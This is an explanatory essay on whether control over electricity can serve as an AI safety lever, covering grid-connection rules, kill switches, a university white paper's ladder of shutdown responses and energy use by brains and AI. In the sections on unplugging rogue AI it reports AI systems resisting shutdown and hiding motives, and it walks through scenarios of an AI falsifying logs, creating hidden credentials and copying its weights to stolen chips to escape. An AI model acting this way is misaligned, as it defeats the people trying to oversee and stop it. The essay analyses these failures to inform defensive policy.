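An off switch is much more useful if somebody already knows which site to cut off, what else runs there and whether the building can run without the grid. Utilities and regulators could collect that information years earlier, when a developer first asks for a connection. On this more modest view, control over electricity is most useful before any emergency, because the connection request lets authorities ask questions and attach conditions.

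The fullest statement of the view is *There May Be Powerful AI Safety Levers in the Energy Sector*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026 by Benevolent_Rain, a pseudonymous writer who has worked in wind energy. Benevolent_Rain argues that every other safeguard can fail. Tests can miss a dangerous ability, developers can cut corners under competition, and buyers can smuggle chips. Energy rules would fail too, but partly for different reasons, so they might catch cases that the other safeguards missed. Benevolent_Rain doesn't claim that energy rules would make AI safe and doesn't recommend any particular rule.

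### Questions before the connection

A large electricity customer already has to tell the utility how many megawatts it wants. Benevolent_Rain suggests also asking who owns the site, who its main computing customers are, whether it will train or serve the most capable models, whether foreign actors can use it, and whether its backup generators could keep it running if its power were cut.

The closest precedent comes from cryptocurrency mining. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's state-owned utility, had received requests for more than 18,000 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *Hydro-Québec's new framework for digital currency miners*. The province's energy board responded by creating a separate class of customer and reserving a new block of 300 megawatts for it. The class covers anyone who devotes at least 50 kilowatts of capacity to mining a cryptocurrency or maintaining one for pay, so membership depends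 on what the computers calculate.

Hydro-Québec's *Québec's blockchain industry* requires a company to declare the use, name a representative and accept a non-firm supply, which the utility may interrupt, before requesting a connection. Hydro-Québec can give the company two hours' notice to cut its demand to 5% of its highest level in the past 12 months, for up to 300 hours a year. Projects of 5 megawatts or more also need a minister's authorisation, and on a separate page Hydro-Québec asks for government authorisation for 50 kilowatts or more.

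A Hydro-Québec spokesman told The Narwhal's *Bitcoin miners are eating up Canada's electricity* that miners would quickly have used up the spare capacity and pushed up everyone's rates. None of this concerned AI safety, but it shows that a utility can ask what a customer's computers are for and treat the customer differently depending on the answer.

### Checking the answers

One objection is that energy regulators know little about AI. Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* reports that AI's demand for power was a major topic at CERAWeek, the energy industry's largest annual gathering, but that people there had little to say about how to govern AI.

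Benevolent_Rain's answer is to divide the work between the utility and a specialist authority. Utilities often don't inspect a new building's wiring themselves, but wait for the responsible inspector to approve it before connecting the supply. In the same way, an AI safety or cybersecurity authority could audit a site's claims about its workloads, customers and shutdown procedures, and the utility would wait for the result. Security checks would also be familiar to the industry, since North American grid companies already have to follow cybersecurity standards.

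I think this answers the objection only if the inspecting authority exists and has competent staff. The grid connection gives it leverage over the developer, but no expertise. It would also have a harder job than an electrical inspector, because wiring stays where it is, while the same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next. (Meters might reveal some of this.)

Customers also have to face a penalty for lying about how they use power. Benevolent_Rain notes that in Québec, a customer who declared some other use but is found to be mining cryptocurrency within five years faces different connection costs. Under Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026), unauthorised consumption also costs about 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly three to four times the authorised rate.

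The limit on consumption during a curtailment works the same way. A customer who ignores it pays one Canadian dollar for each kilowatt-hour above the 5%. An H100 site draws about a kilowatt per chip, so an AI company whose chips each earned well over a dollar an hour could keep them running and pay the penalty. A safety rule copied from this tariff would need a penalty that the richest companies couldn't treat as a running cost.

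### Conditions on access

Disclosure gives authorities little influence unless something the developer wants depends on it. Benevolent_Rain lists possible conditions covering whether a site gets a connection, how much capacity it gets and how soon, whether its supply is firm, what it pays, and whether it can expand later.

Ireland already sets demanding conditions for new data centres. Data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the energy regulator, the CRU. Under the policy the CRU published in December 2025, a new data centre has to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the most it can draw from the grid. It also has to meet 80% of its annual demand from additional Irish renewable projects, and has six years to reach that share. The policy's stated aims are to keep the grid reliable and meet the national renewable energy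 targets.

According to the law firm Matheson's summary, *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), sites below 1 megavolt-ampere (roughly a megawatt) are exempt. For sites of 10 megavolt-amperes or more, the generation or storage must have its own connection and meter and take part in the wholesale market, and the data centre can't reach its full capacity until that generation or storage is in place. If the owner later fails to meet these requirements, the grid operators can reduce the site's permitted capacity or make its supply non-firm. An AI safety rule would need this kind of continuing control over a site.

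However, a data centre that meets the generation requirement has no separate duty to cut its demand when the grid is in trouble. That makes sense for a regulator worried about blackouts, but it works against the goal of making AI sites easy to interrupt. The Irish policy is good evidence that governments can impose conditions, though its particular conditions could make a site harder to control.

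Singapore goes further and chooses who gets capacity. It stopped construction of new data centres in 2019, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*, and later began to allocate capacity through competitions. The Economic Development Board (EDB) offered at least 200 megawatts in its fact sheet *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). Applicants had to design a site whose total energy use was at most 1.25 times that of its computers, and power at least half of the new capacity from approved green sources. They also had to explain how they would strengthen Singapore as a hub for technology such as AI. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* reports that four operators provisionally received a total of 200 megawatts, less than a fifth of what the largest AI site can draw.

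A government that chooses which applicants get power can favour some of them unfairly. The board assesses applications "holistically", and it runs a separate scheme for companies that promise outsized strategic and economic benefits. If safety became another criterion, officials could use it to protect a national champion or punish a critic. Disclosure carries a similar risk, because a government could use a list of a data centre's customers to watch or censor them. Benevolent_Rain acknowledges these risks and proposes clear thresholds, confidentiality, time limits, logs and later review.

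*Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, a short post by an electricity specialist, goes further and suggests that governments could require a kill switch at data centres for the sake of the grid. Horn counts it as an advantage that even local newspapers rarely cover electricity rules. He may be right that this would be quicker than passing an AI law. But low scrutiny would also make abuse harder to notice, and a rule justified by the health of the grid gives officials little basis for asking about AI models.

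### Reports after the connection

A site can become much more dangerous without drawing more power, for example if its owner installs a more capable model, sells computing to a new customer or replaces the chips. Benevolent_Rain therefore suggests ongoing reporting of such changes, resale to unknown customers and any expansion of backup power.

The European Union already requires annual reports from data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. As Benevolent_Rain describes the rules, owners report their energy and water use, their waste heat and whether they provide grid services. The reports are meant to improve energy efficiency and don't cover workloads.

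Agreements to use less power when the grid is short are a less obvious way to inspect what data centres do. Google has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to a gigawatt at critical times. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes trials of such flexibility involving more than twenty utilities and large cloud companies. Before an operator can promise a reduction, it has to sort its work into what can wait and what can't. Training can often pause, while a service that a hospital relies on may have to continue. The utility could ask for that classification for practical reasons, and the authorities would also learn from it what an emergency cut would interrupt. This seems to me the most promising of the options, because operators get something in return, such as a faster connection.

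How much any of these rules would catch depends on the threshold. The table shows how long the earlier example, a 10²⁵-FLOP training run on H100 chips, would take at a single site just below each limit.

| Threshold | Existing rule | Time needed just below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | Ireland's requirements for the largest sites | 29 days |
| 1 megawatt | Ireland's exemption for small sites | Nearly 10 months |
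| 500 kilowatts | EU reporting | 19 months |
| 50 kilowatts | Québec's blockchain tariff | 16 years |

A 50-kilowatt threshold would catch nearly any run of that size today. It is 1/200 of the size at which satellites reliably find data centres, but it would also cover many ordinary server rooms. Québec can set its limit this low because it asks about only one use of computers.

Thresholds also become less effective as chips improve. With chips ten times as efficient, the 16 years would shrink to 19 months. A developer could divide the work among several sites that each stay under the limit, unless the rule counts all of an owner's sites together. Running a trained model can take far less power than training it, so a limit designed to catch training may miss the copies that people later use.

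### Private generation

Rules that apply only to grid connections give developers a reason to avoid the grid. Benevolent_Rain asks whether large private power plants for AI should need their own safety review, and whether duties to reduce demand should apply to a site's own generators as well as its grid supply. The same questions apply to batteries, private lines and fuel contracts.

The case is least developed for data centres that run on gas without a grid connection. Matheson reports that the Irish regulator considers such data centres to be out of line with national policy, but that its decision sets no specific requirements for those that apply for gas. Gas pipelines could also serve as a point of permission, since someone has to approve and operate them. Rules for these data centres would have to come soon to matter, because the IEA expects a large amount of on-site gas generation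 at data centres by 2030.

### Shortage as a brake

A shortage of electricity where developers want to build can also slow AI, even without any safety rule. Connections can take years, and some places have stopped accepting new sites. The Logic reports that Québec stopped issuing permits for new cryptocurrency mining operations in 2018 and declared a formal moratorium in 2023, and argues that nearly the same case could be made against AI data centres. Ireland's regulator said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but its 2021 criteria amounted to one in practice, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

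A freeze on new connections takes a long time to reduce consumption. The Irish grid operator expects data centre consumption to rise from 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 14.6 in 2034 because of contracts already signed. There is also little sign of a global slowdown, since consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025. Nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without the local limits, but I suspect they have mostly changed where companies build.

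Higher prices may have a similar effect. In February 2026, Hydro-Québec proposed that new data centres above 5 megawatts pay 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly double its usual price for large customers (Lethbridge Herald, *Hydro-Québec proposes doubling electricity rates for energy-hungry data centres*, 2026). Hydro-Québec says the increase is meant to make these customers cover the costs of their demand (*A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains*, 2026). Existing sites would get a shrinking discount until March 2030. The province's energy board, the Régie de l'énergie (2026), held hearings on the proposal in October.

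When Québec restricted cryptocurrency miners, The Narwhal predicted that they would look to other provinces. AI developers can also move, though not so easily, because few places have a spare gigawatt. Moving therefore delays them, and if the queues for grid connections were long everywhere, they would slow developers substantially. But developers can also build their own power plants. An exhibit at the Québec hearings was an August 2026 article about an immense gas plant that Amazon is having built for its data centres in Texas. A shortage severe enough to slow AI also gives developers a strong reason to leave the grid, and a site that leaves no longer has to answer the utility's questions or meet its conditions.

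A shortage also slows careful and careless developers alike, and it rewards whoever gets the most computing out of each watt, which would tend to make AI harder to detect by its power use. The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI but has spent much of his time correcting exaggerated claims about data centres' environmental impact, doubts that the public backlash against data centres will do much for safety on its own. He thinks at best it could get many more people to think seriously about AI. He says he isn't very confident of this, but his view fits the evidence from Ireland and Québec, where officials were worried about capacity and cost.

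The risk of driving developers away also limits how strict any one country's safety conditions can be. A short form and a quick audit probably wouldn't send a gigawatt project abroad, but a two-year review might. The World Economic Forum argues that countries that make AI sites' electricity use flexible by default will find it easier to attract them without harming the rest of the grid. If so, at least one useful condition, flexibility, could give developers a reason to stay.

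### Electricity compared with chips

In *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*, Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025) add energy, along with people and organisations, to an earlier framework that treated AI as a product of algorithms, data and computing power. They call energy "a key lever" because governments can approve, restrict or modify energy projects, and they expect it to become a decisive factor in how AI develops. They also found that, as of June 2024, neither the European Union nor China regulated AI-related energy use.

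The paper asserts the importance of energy more than it demonstrates it. It does, however, cite a report by Sastry and colleagues on why computing hardware is such a good target for regulation, and the same four reasons make a fair test for electricity:

- **Detectability.** A utility knows about many sites that satellites would miss. Chips are small enough to smuggle, but they are hard to hide once thousands of them are running together.
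- **Exclusivity.** Export controls can keep chips from a buyer, and a utility can refuse a new customer. Only the utility keeps its hold afterwards, and it loses that hold if the customer leaves the grid.
- **Quantifiability.** A meter measures energy precisely. Gao and colleagues suggest using it as a proxy for the amount of computation, but the conversion changes as chips and software become more efficient.
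- **Concentration of supply.** Rules applied at TSMC reach most of the world's advanced AI chips. Electricity can come from a gas field, a river or a desert full of solar panels, in nearly any country.

The last difference is the most important. A few governments acting together could restrict the supply of advanced chips everywhere, but they could not do anything comparable with electricity. A government that could control only one of the two should therefore choose chips.

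Power records can complement chip sales records, because anyone who obtains smuggled chips still needs electricity to run them. Suppose sales records show that a company bought 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts, and the company then asks for a 100-megawatt connection. It may be planning to expand, or it may have unrecorded chips, and an inspector with both figures would at least know to ask.

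## The case that power is an unreliable control

Sceptics accept that a computer stops when it loses power, but they doubt that people would find the right computers, agree to switch them off and reach all of them before the AI system moved elsewhere. Michael Vermeer of RAND thinks stopping AI in a single building could be trivially easy, but says in Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that doing so globally would be almost impossible.

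### What makes a system hard to unplug

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up a question that officials asked its author during a visit to Britain's Foreign Office. The essay describes six properties that can make a system hard to shut down, any of which might be enough by itself. It mostly leaves aside whether an AI would want to avoid shutdown. A system without that desire can still have some of these properties, because its developers built them in or people came to rely on it.

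One property is rapid growth in power. Nobody can stop an explosive halfway through detonation, and an AI whose abilities grew quickly enough could leave people just as little time to react. The essay's main example is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones. Its author thinks faster ways to shut down data centres might be "a minor palliative". This seems right, since most of the delay comes from noticing a problem and deciding how to respond.

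Harm can also go unnoticed. Builders used asbestos for decades before most people understood how dangerous it was. People might not realise how powerful an AI system has become, or they might know but see no sign that it is doing damage. Electricity readings do little to reveal hidden damage, because a computer can draw the same power whether it is managing a hospital's records or stealing them.

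Redundancy makes the shutdown itself harder. The internet keeps working when a cable fails because its equipment reroutes the data. Software engineers design large services similarly and consider it a serious flaw if the failure of one part can stop the whole service. The essay's author, drawing on experience in software engineering, says engineers explicitly plan for someone cutting power to some of their machines. An ordinary AI service might therefore survive a power cut just because its developers wanted it to be reliable.

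Cutting power is less likely to stop a system that runs at many sites. Suppose any one site can keep the system going and each attempt to shut down a site has an independent 95% chance of success. The chance of stopping the system is then 95% if it runs at one site, 60% if it runs at ten and 8% if it runs at fifty.

Dependence on an AI system could also make people unwilling to cut its power. Governments rescue large banks because so many people would suffer if they collapsed, and a telephone network would be even harder to do without. If hospitals and businesses come to rely on an AI system, shutting it down will do more damage, and the people harmed will have a reason to resist. The essay predicts that the most immediate obstacles will come from dependence, and that emotional attachment to AI systems may matter as much as economic reliance. A system is easiest to give up when it is new,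 but people have the least evidence at that point that they should.

The other two properties in the essay are defence and expansion. Defence includes weapons and hacking, but also publicity and legal protection, which large companies already use when someone tries to restrict them. Computer viruses are an example of expansion, since cleaning one machine leaves the copies on others. According to the essay, expansion is especially difficult because it often leads to the other properties. Licensing and monitoring computing resources might help before a system starts copying itself freely, but would probably be too late afterwards.

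This is all argument from analogy, so it can show how a shutdown might fail but not how likely that is. It is most convincing about redundancy and copying, which are normal features of software today. It is much more speculative whether an AI could gain power too fast for anyone to respond, or defend itself by force.

### Why companies might leave it running

Even a system that is easy to switch off will keep running if its owner doesn't want to stop it. *Can we just pull the plug?* makes this argument in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence. The most capable AI systems earn money in corporate data centres, and companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue.

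AI systems have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off switches, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that companies found reasons to dismiss such warning signs, for example that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived, and left their models online. Some of those reasons may have been good, but a company that can explain away every warning will see no reason to use the switch until an AI is capable enough to escape.

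Vermeer agrees about the incentives. He told Hall they are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one would be trivial to build, because a shutdown harms competitiveness and operations.

Suppose a day's shutdown would cost a developer $50 million, and its staff think there is a 1% chance that an alarm is real. If a real incident would cost the public $100 billion, the expected damage is $1 billion, and the shutdown is worthwhile. But if the developer would lose only $2 billion, its expected loss is $20 million, and it can expect to save money by ignoring the alarm. Making developers pay for more of the damage would narrow the gap between their losses and the public's, though no company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

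Another remedy is to settle the decision in advance. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. Axios reports that OpenAI aims for fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that every data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. Hesitation would then lead to a shutdown, whereas with an ordinary breaker it leaves the system running. However, a switch that could stop an AI company's computers within a minute would be an attractive target, and The Indian Express (2026) notes that hackers might seize control of a kill switch. It also notes that changes of this kind to chip designs could take years.

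### The Brown University ladder

If a company won't act, the government might order the utility to disconnect the site. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that American officials could not do this quickly and legally. It calls cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop" and argues that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts.

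Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) argues that the obstacle to cutting off an AI's power is mainly legal. Electricity law has no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site on the grounds that its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order it, but by then the AI could have copied itself.

Colgan and colleagues place grid disconnection last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

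| Rung | Action | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
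| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect it from networks | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

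A last-resort control matters only if the others fail. They could fail in four ways: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree in time that they have lost control. If these failures were independent and each had a one in ten chance, all four would occur together once in 10,000 cases. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause them all by deceiving or coercing the people responsible, so a hostile system would aim to cause all four together.

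The white paper's pessimistic conclusion applies mainly to cutting off grid power. A data centre operator can also cut power to the computers with breakers inside the building, downstream of the batteries and generators. This belongs on the fourth rung of the ladder, and it is much closer to what most people mean by pulling the plug. It works if the operator cooperates, or if a court forces it to comply in time.

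Colgan and colleagues base their case for cutting power as a last resort on what they call a middle-range scenario, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify. They expect a power cut to be most wanted then. Gentler measures should be enough for minor incidents, and if a system threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

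In one scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The original model's developer can't shut the system down because it has no control over the adapted version or its computers. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list to revoke, and hides the problem from the firm with false logs. It then starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, while adapting faster than the defenders can respond.

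This is a believable way for the first three rungs to fail together, but it is less clear why the fourth would. The data centre operator is a separate company with many other customers, and it could cut power to the firm's racks without blacking out the building. It might hesitate to break a contract because of an outsider's accusation, especially when the firm's own records look normal. But persuading one operator would be easier than persuading a utility to disconnect every customer in the building.

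Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include difficulty locating the AI, legal and institutional uncertainties, and on-site backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connections. They argue that current policy proposals don't solve these problems because the proposals deal with who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

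Grid disconnection would have even less effect on sites that mainly generate their own electricity. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports 12 such projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity.

### More places to run than to train

Locating the AI is hard partly because serving a model takes far less computing than training it, as Colgan and colleagues emphasise. A dangerous system could therefore run at sites that are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

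By a common rule of thumb, training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6*ND* FLOP, while running it takes about 2*N* FLOP for each token it reads or writes.

Training a model with 10¹¹ weights on 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the earlier example that occupied 10,000 H100 chips for 29 days. Generating a million tokens with the trained model, enough for several long books, takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one fifty-millionth as much. If each weight takes one byte, the model fits in the memory of two H100s.

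The 10,000 chips that trained the model could therefore run about 5,000 copies of it. Unlike the chips in a training run, the copies don't have to work in step, so they could run in 5,000 different buildings, each with two chips. A satellite would not find such a site by its cooling equipment, and the site's power draw would be far below even Québec's 50-kilowatt threshold. Larger models need more chips, but a model with a trillion weights would fit on 13 H100s if each weight took one byte.

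(Serving uses more electricity than training in total because so many people use AI. An escaped system wouldn't have to answer their requests.)

This weakens the case for power as an off switch more than the case for inspection. An authority that monitors large sites can still learn who is training the most capable models, but once the weights have left a site, it can no longer infer where the model is running from the site's location.

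### When a partial control buys time

Supporters can reply that a power cut doesn't have to end a threat to be useful, because slowing it down may give people time to deal with it in other ways. Whether this works depends first on how quickly the system can move. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to AI agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and say that a power cut is unlikely to work against one that can do so before people detect it and issue an order. With backup power included, the condition is roughly:

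time to detect + time to order the cut + time on backup power < time to move

Copying the weights could be quick. A trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take about nine days. Setting such a limit in advance could therefore make a later power cut much more useful. The system would also need to find suitable chips at the other end, which might take longer than the copying.

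The middle-range scenario meets this condition only if something else keeps the AI in place. The AI has been at work for weeks before anyone notices, and it has access to hundreds of organisations, some of which may own suitable chips. A power cut would help if, for example, the AI couldn't obtain its own weights or had never tried to move.

Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. They could also limit what a system can do after it has spread. A system that loses 5,000 copies at one large site and keeps 50 on stolen chips can do about 1% as much work. This would slow an attack on hundreds of organisations, giving defenders time to change passwords and repair their systems. Reducing the number of copies would help much less if a single copy could cause a catastrophe.

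*Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, an online essay, suggests that if AI quickly became far more capable than people, the first system to pose a serious threat of takeover would probably also be the last, and nobody would have a chance to oppose it. But AI agents' abilities have been uneven, and they have been particularly weak at long-term planning. If that continues, some dangerous systems may have flaws that people can exploit, and a few extra days could make a difference.

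Cutting the power is least likely to buy time against an AI that plans well enough to wait. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a smarter-than-human AI would conceal its plans until it could escape, perhaps to a data centre in a hostile state or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. In that case, by the time people learned they needed to cut the power, the AI would no longer depend on the site they could reach.

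## How much energy brains and AI systems use for the same work

Hopes that energy will naturally limit AI, or that people could shut it down by cutting its power, depend on how much energy intelligent work takes. The human brain does a great deal of this work on about 20 watts. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) calls brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known and notes that a brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. But a machine that draws a million times as much power may also do a million times as much work, so a fair comparison needs the energy each uses for the same task.

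### What the brain spends its energy on

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, or close to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Brain cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, a molecule that powers most of what they do.

Much of the ATP is used to pump ions. A neuron keeps more sodium outside its membrane and more potassium inside, which produces a voltage called the resting potential. Ions leak across the membrane, so the pumps have to run even when the neuron is not firing. When it fires, sodium rushes in and a pulse of voltage, called a spike, travels along its output fibre, the axon. The spike releases chemicals at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and these chemicals let ions into the receiving cells. The pumps then push the ions back.

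*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates how energy is used in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which accounts for about 44% of the brain's energy use. Neurons use 28% of the neocortex's energy to maintain their resting potentials, and glia, the supporting cells, use 10% to maintain theirs. Restoring the ions that spikes displace takes another 13%. Most of the rest goes to upkeep unrelated to signalling, such as moving materials along the cell.

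A single spike uses about 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules, just over half of them in the receiving cells. Lennie divided the energy available for spikes by the energy each one uses and by the 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons in the neocortex. The result is enough energy for each neuron to fire an average of 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds. A neuron sending a strong signal fires about 50 times a second, so only one neuron in 312 (0.16/50) can send a strong signal at any moment, and only if all the others stay silent. An average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

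These figures are uncertain. Under Lennie's most generous assumptions, about one neuron in 50 could be busy. Later budgets also divide the energy differently. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* attributes 44% of neurons' energy use to synapses, 16% to spikes, 15% to resting potentials and 25% to housekeeping. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports measurements showing that spikes use less energy than older budgets assumed, because little more sodium enters the cell than theory requires. But in Lennie's budget, synapses account for most of the energy used by a spike, so even if spikes needed no energy to travel along the neuron, the number of busy neurons would less than double.

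*The restless brain* reports that a mental task often adds less than 5% to the brain's baseline energy use, which makes it harder to say how much energy a thought takes.

### The least energy a computation can use

The Landauer limit on the energy needed to erase a bit holds whatever the computer is made of. The usual derivation uses an imaginary box containing a single gas molecule. The box stores a 0 when the molecule is in the left half and a 1 when it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 without knowing its value, so the molecule has to end up on the left wherever it started.

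A piston can do this by pushing in from the right until only the left half of the box remains. One molecule at temperature *T* in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work needed to halve the volume slowly at constant temperature is the pressure added up over the change in volume:

*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V*, from half the box to the full box, = *kT* ln 2

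The molecule is no hotter afterwards, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. This is the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most 20 / (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or roughly 10²². (Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10²² because he used a value for the limit that is less than half the correct one.)

The limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer, which could run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Ordinary hardware uses far more than the limit, and Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, represents the excess as a factor that multiplies the minimum.

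How close the brain comes to the physical limit depends on what counts as its computation. Sandberg cites a simple model in which a neuron loses about one bit of information with each spike. If each of 10¹¹ neurons spiked once a second, the brain would erase 10¹¹ bits a second, which requires at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. By that measure, the brain uses almost 10¹¹ times the minimum power.

But the work may also include everything that happens electrically at each synapse. The detailed neuron model that Sandberg discusses takes about 1.2 million FLOP to simulate one small piece of a neuron for a second. Treating each of the brain's 8 × 10¹⁴ synapses as a separate piece would take about 10²¹ FLOP per second. If each FLOP erased ten bits, even a perfect conventional computer would need about 28 watts, more than the brain itself uses.

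The brain is either very wasteful of energy or more efficient than any conventional computer could be, depending on whether the details of its electrical activity matter to thinking. Stiefel and Coggan disagree with Sandberg about this. Measuring the energy used to complete a task avoids the question, because it requires no assumption about how the brain computes.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

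Modern chips use most of their energy moving numbers around. Each wire must charge and discharge to carry a signal (*Neuromorphic engineering*), and longer wires take more energy. Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can use about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to figures from a review cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

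In AI chips, the gap between the energy used to fetch data and to compute with it is smaller, but still large. For the H100, Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use figures of 0.52 picojoules per FLOP and 11.68 picojoules per bit read from the chip's main memory. (A picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules.) Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 187 picojoules, while multiplying by it and adding the result takes about 1.

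A standard language model uses all its weights for every token it produces. If a chip handles one conversation at a time, it fetches each weight and uses it once. If it handles a batch of *b* conversations together, one fetch serves them all, and the energy per weight for each token is roughly

187/*b* + 1 picojoules

For a model with 32 billion weights, the formula gives 6 joules per token for a single conversation and 0.08 joules per token for a batch of 128. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement of 0.21 joules per token for a model and batch of those sizes on the B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100. The formula leaves out several things that use energy, including the memory that each conversation needs for the text so far. This memory grows as the conversation gets longer and limits how many conversations fit in a batch.

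The brain also seems to use more energy for communication than for computation. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, define computation narrowly, as what a neuron does with its inputs. An earlier version of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that computation in this sense uses 0.1 watts across the whole cortex, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts.

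The brain stores information in the same synapses that process it, so it doesn't have to fetch its "weights" from a separate memory. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that human synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest of 170 AI chips and systems in a survey holds 0.288 terabytes. A brain can therefore be efficient while following one train of thought, but an AI chip is efficient only when it works on many conversations at once.

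An AI system hiding on a few stolen chips might have few conversations to batch, in which case it would use much more energy per token than a commercial service. But it would not draw more power, because the chips' maximum draw stays the same and the system would work more slowly.

### What AI systems use

Chung and colleagues measured 46 models, including image and video generators, in 1,858 configurations. Language models running on B200 chips at their most efficient settings used an average of 184 joules per chat response, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 18 seconds. When the models solved problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, they used an average of 4,625 joules per response, enough to run the bulb for nearly eight minutes.

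The reasoning responses were about ten times as long, and each token also cost more because longer responses use more memory and leave room for smaller batches. Qwen 3 32B, a model that can work in either mode, shows both effects:

| | Chat | Problem solving with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Energy per token | 0.151 joules | 0.312 joules |
| Energy per response | 95 joules | 2,192 joules |

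*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested 86 models whose weights anyone can download, scoring their answers as well as measuring their energy use. In 44 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, turning reasoning on used about 3.7 times as much energy on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. The score fell in eight of the comparisons, partly because some models reached the length limit before they finished. In a separate test of very long responses, the last tokens took two to five times as much energy as the first.

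Both studies count only the energy used by the AI chips. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that serving a model takes about 1.7 times as much energy once host computers, idle machines and cooling are included.

Company figures for typical requests are higher than the chat average. Google's figure is 0.24 watt-hours, and *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) lists 0.31 from Microsoft Research and 0.34 from OpenAI, a range of about 860 to 1,220 joules. Reasoning can take far more energy. *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives over 33 watt-hours for a long prompt to OpenAI's older o3 model at its high setting, about a hundred times the figure for GPT-4o.

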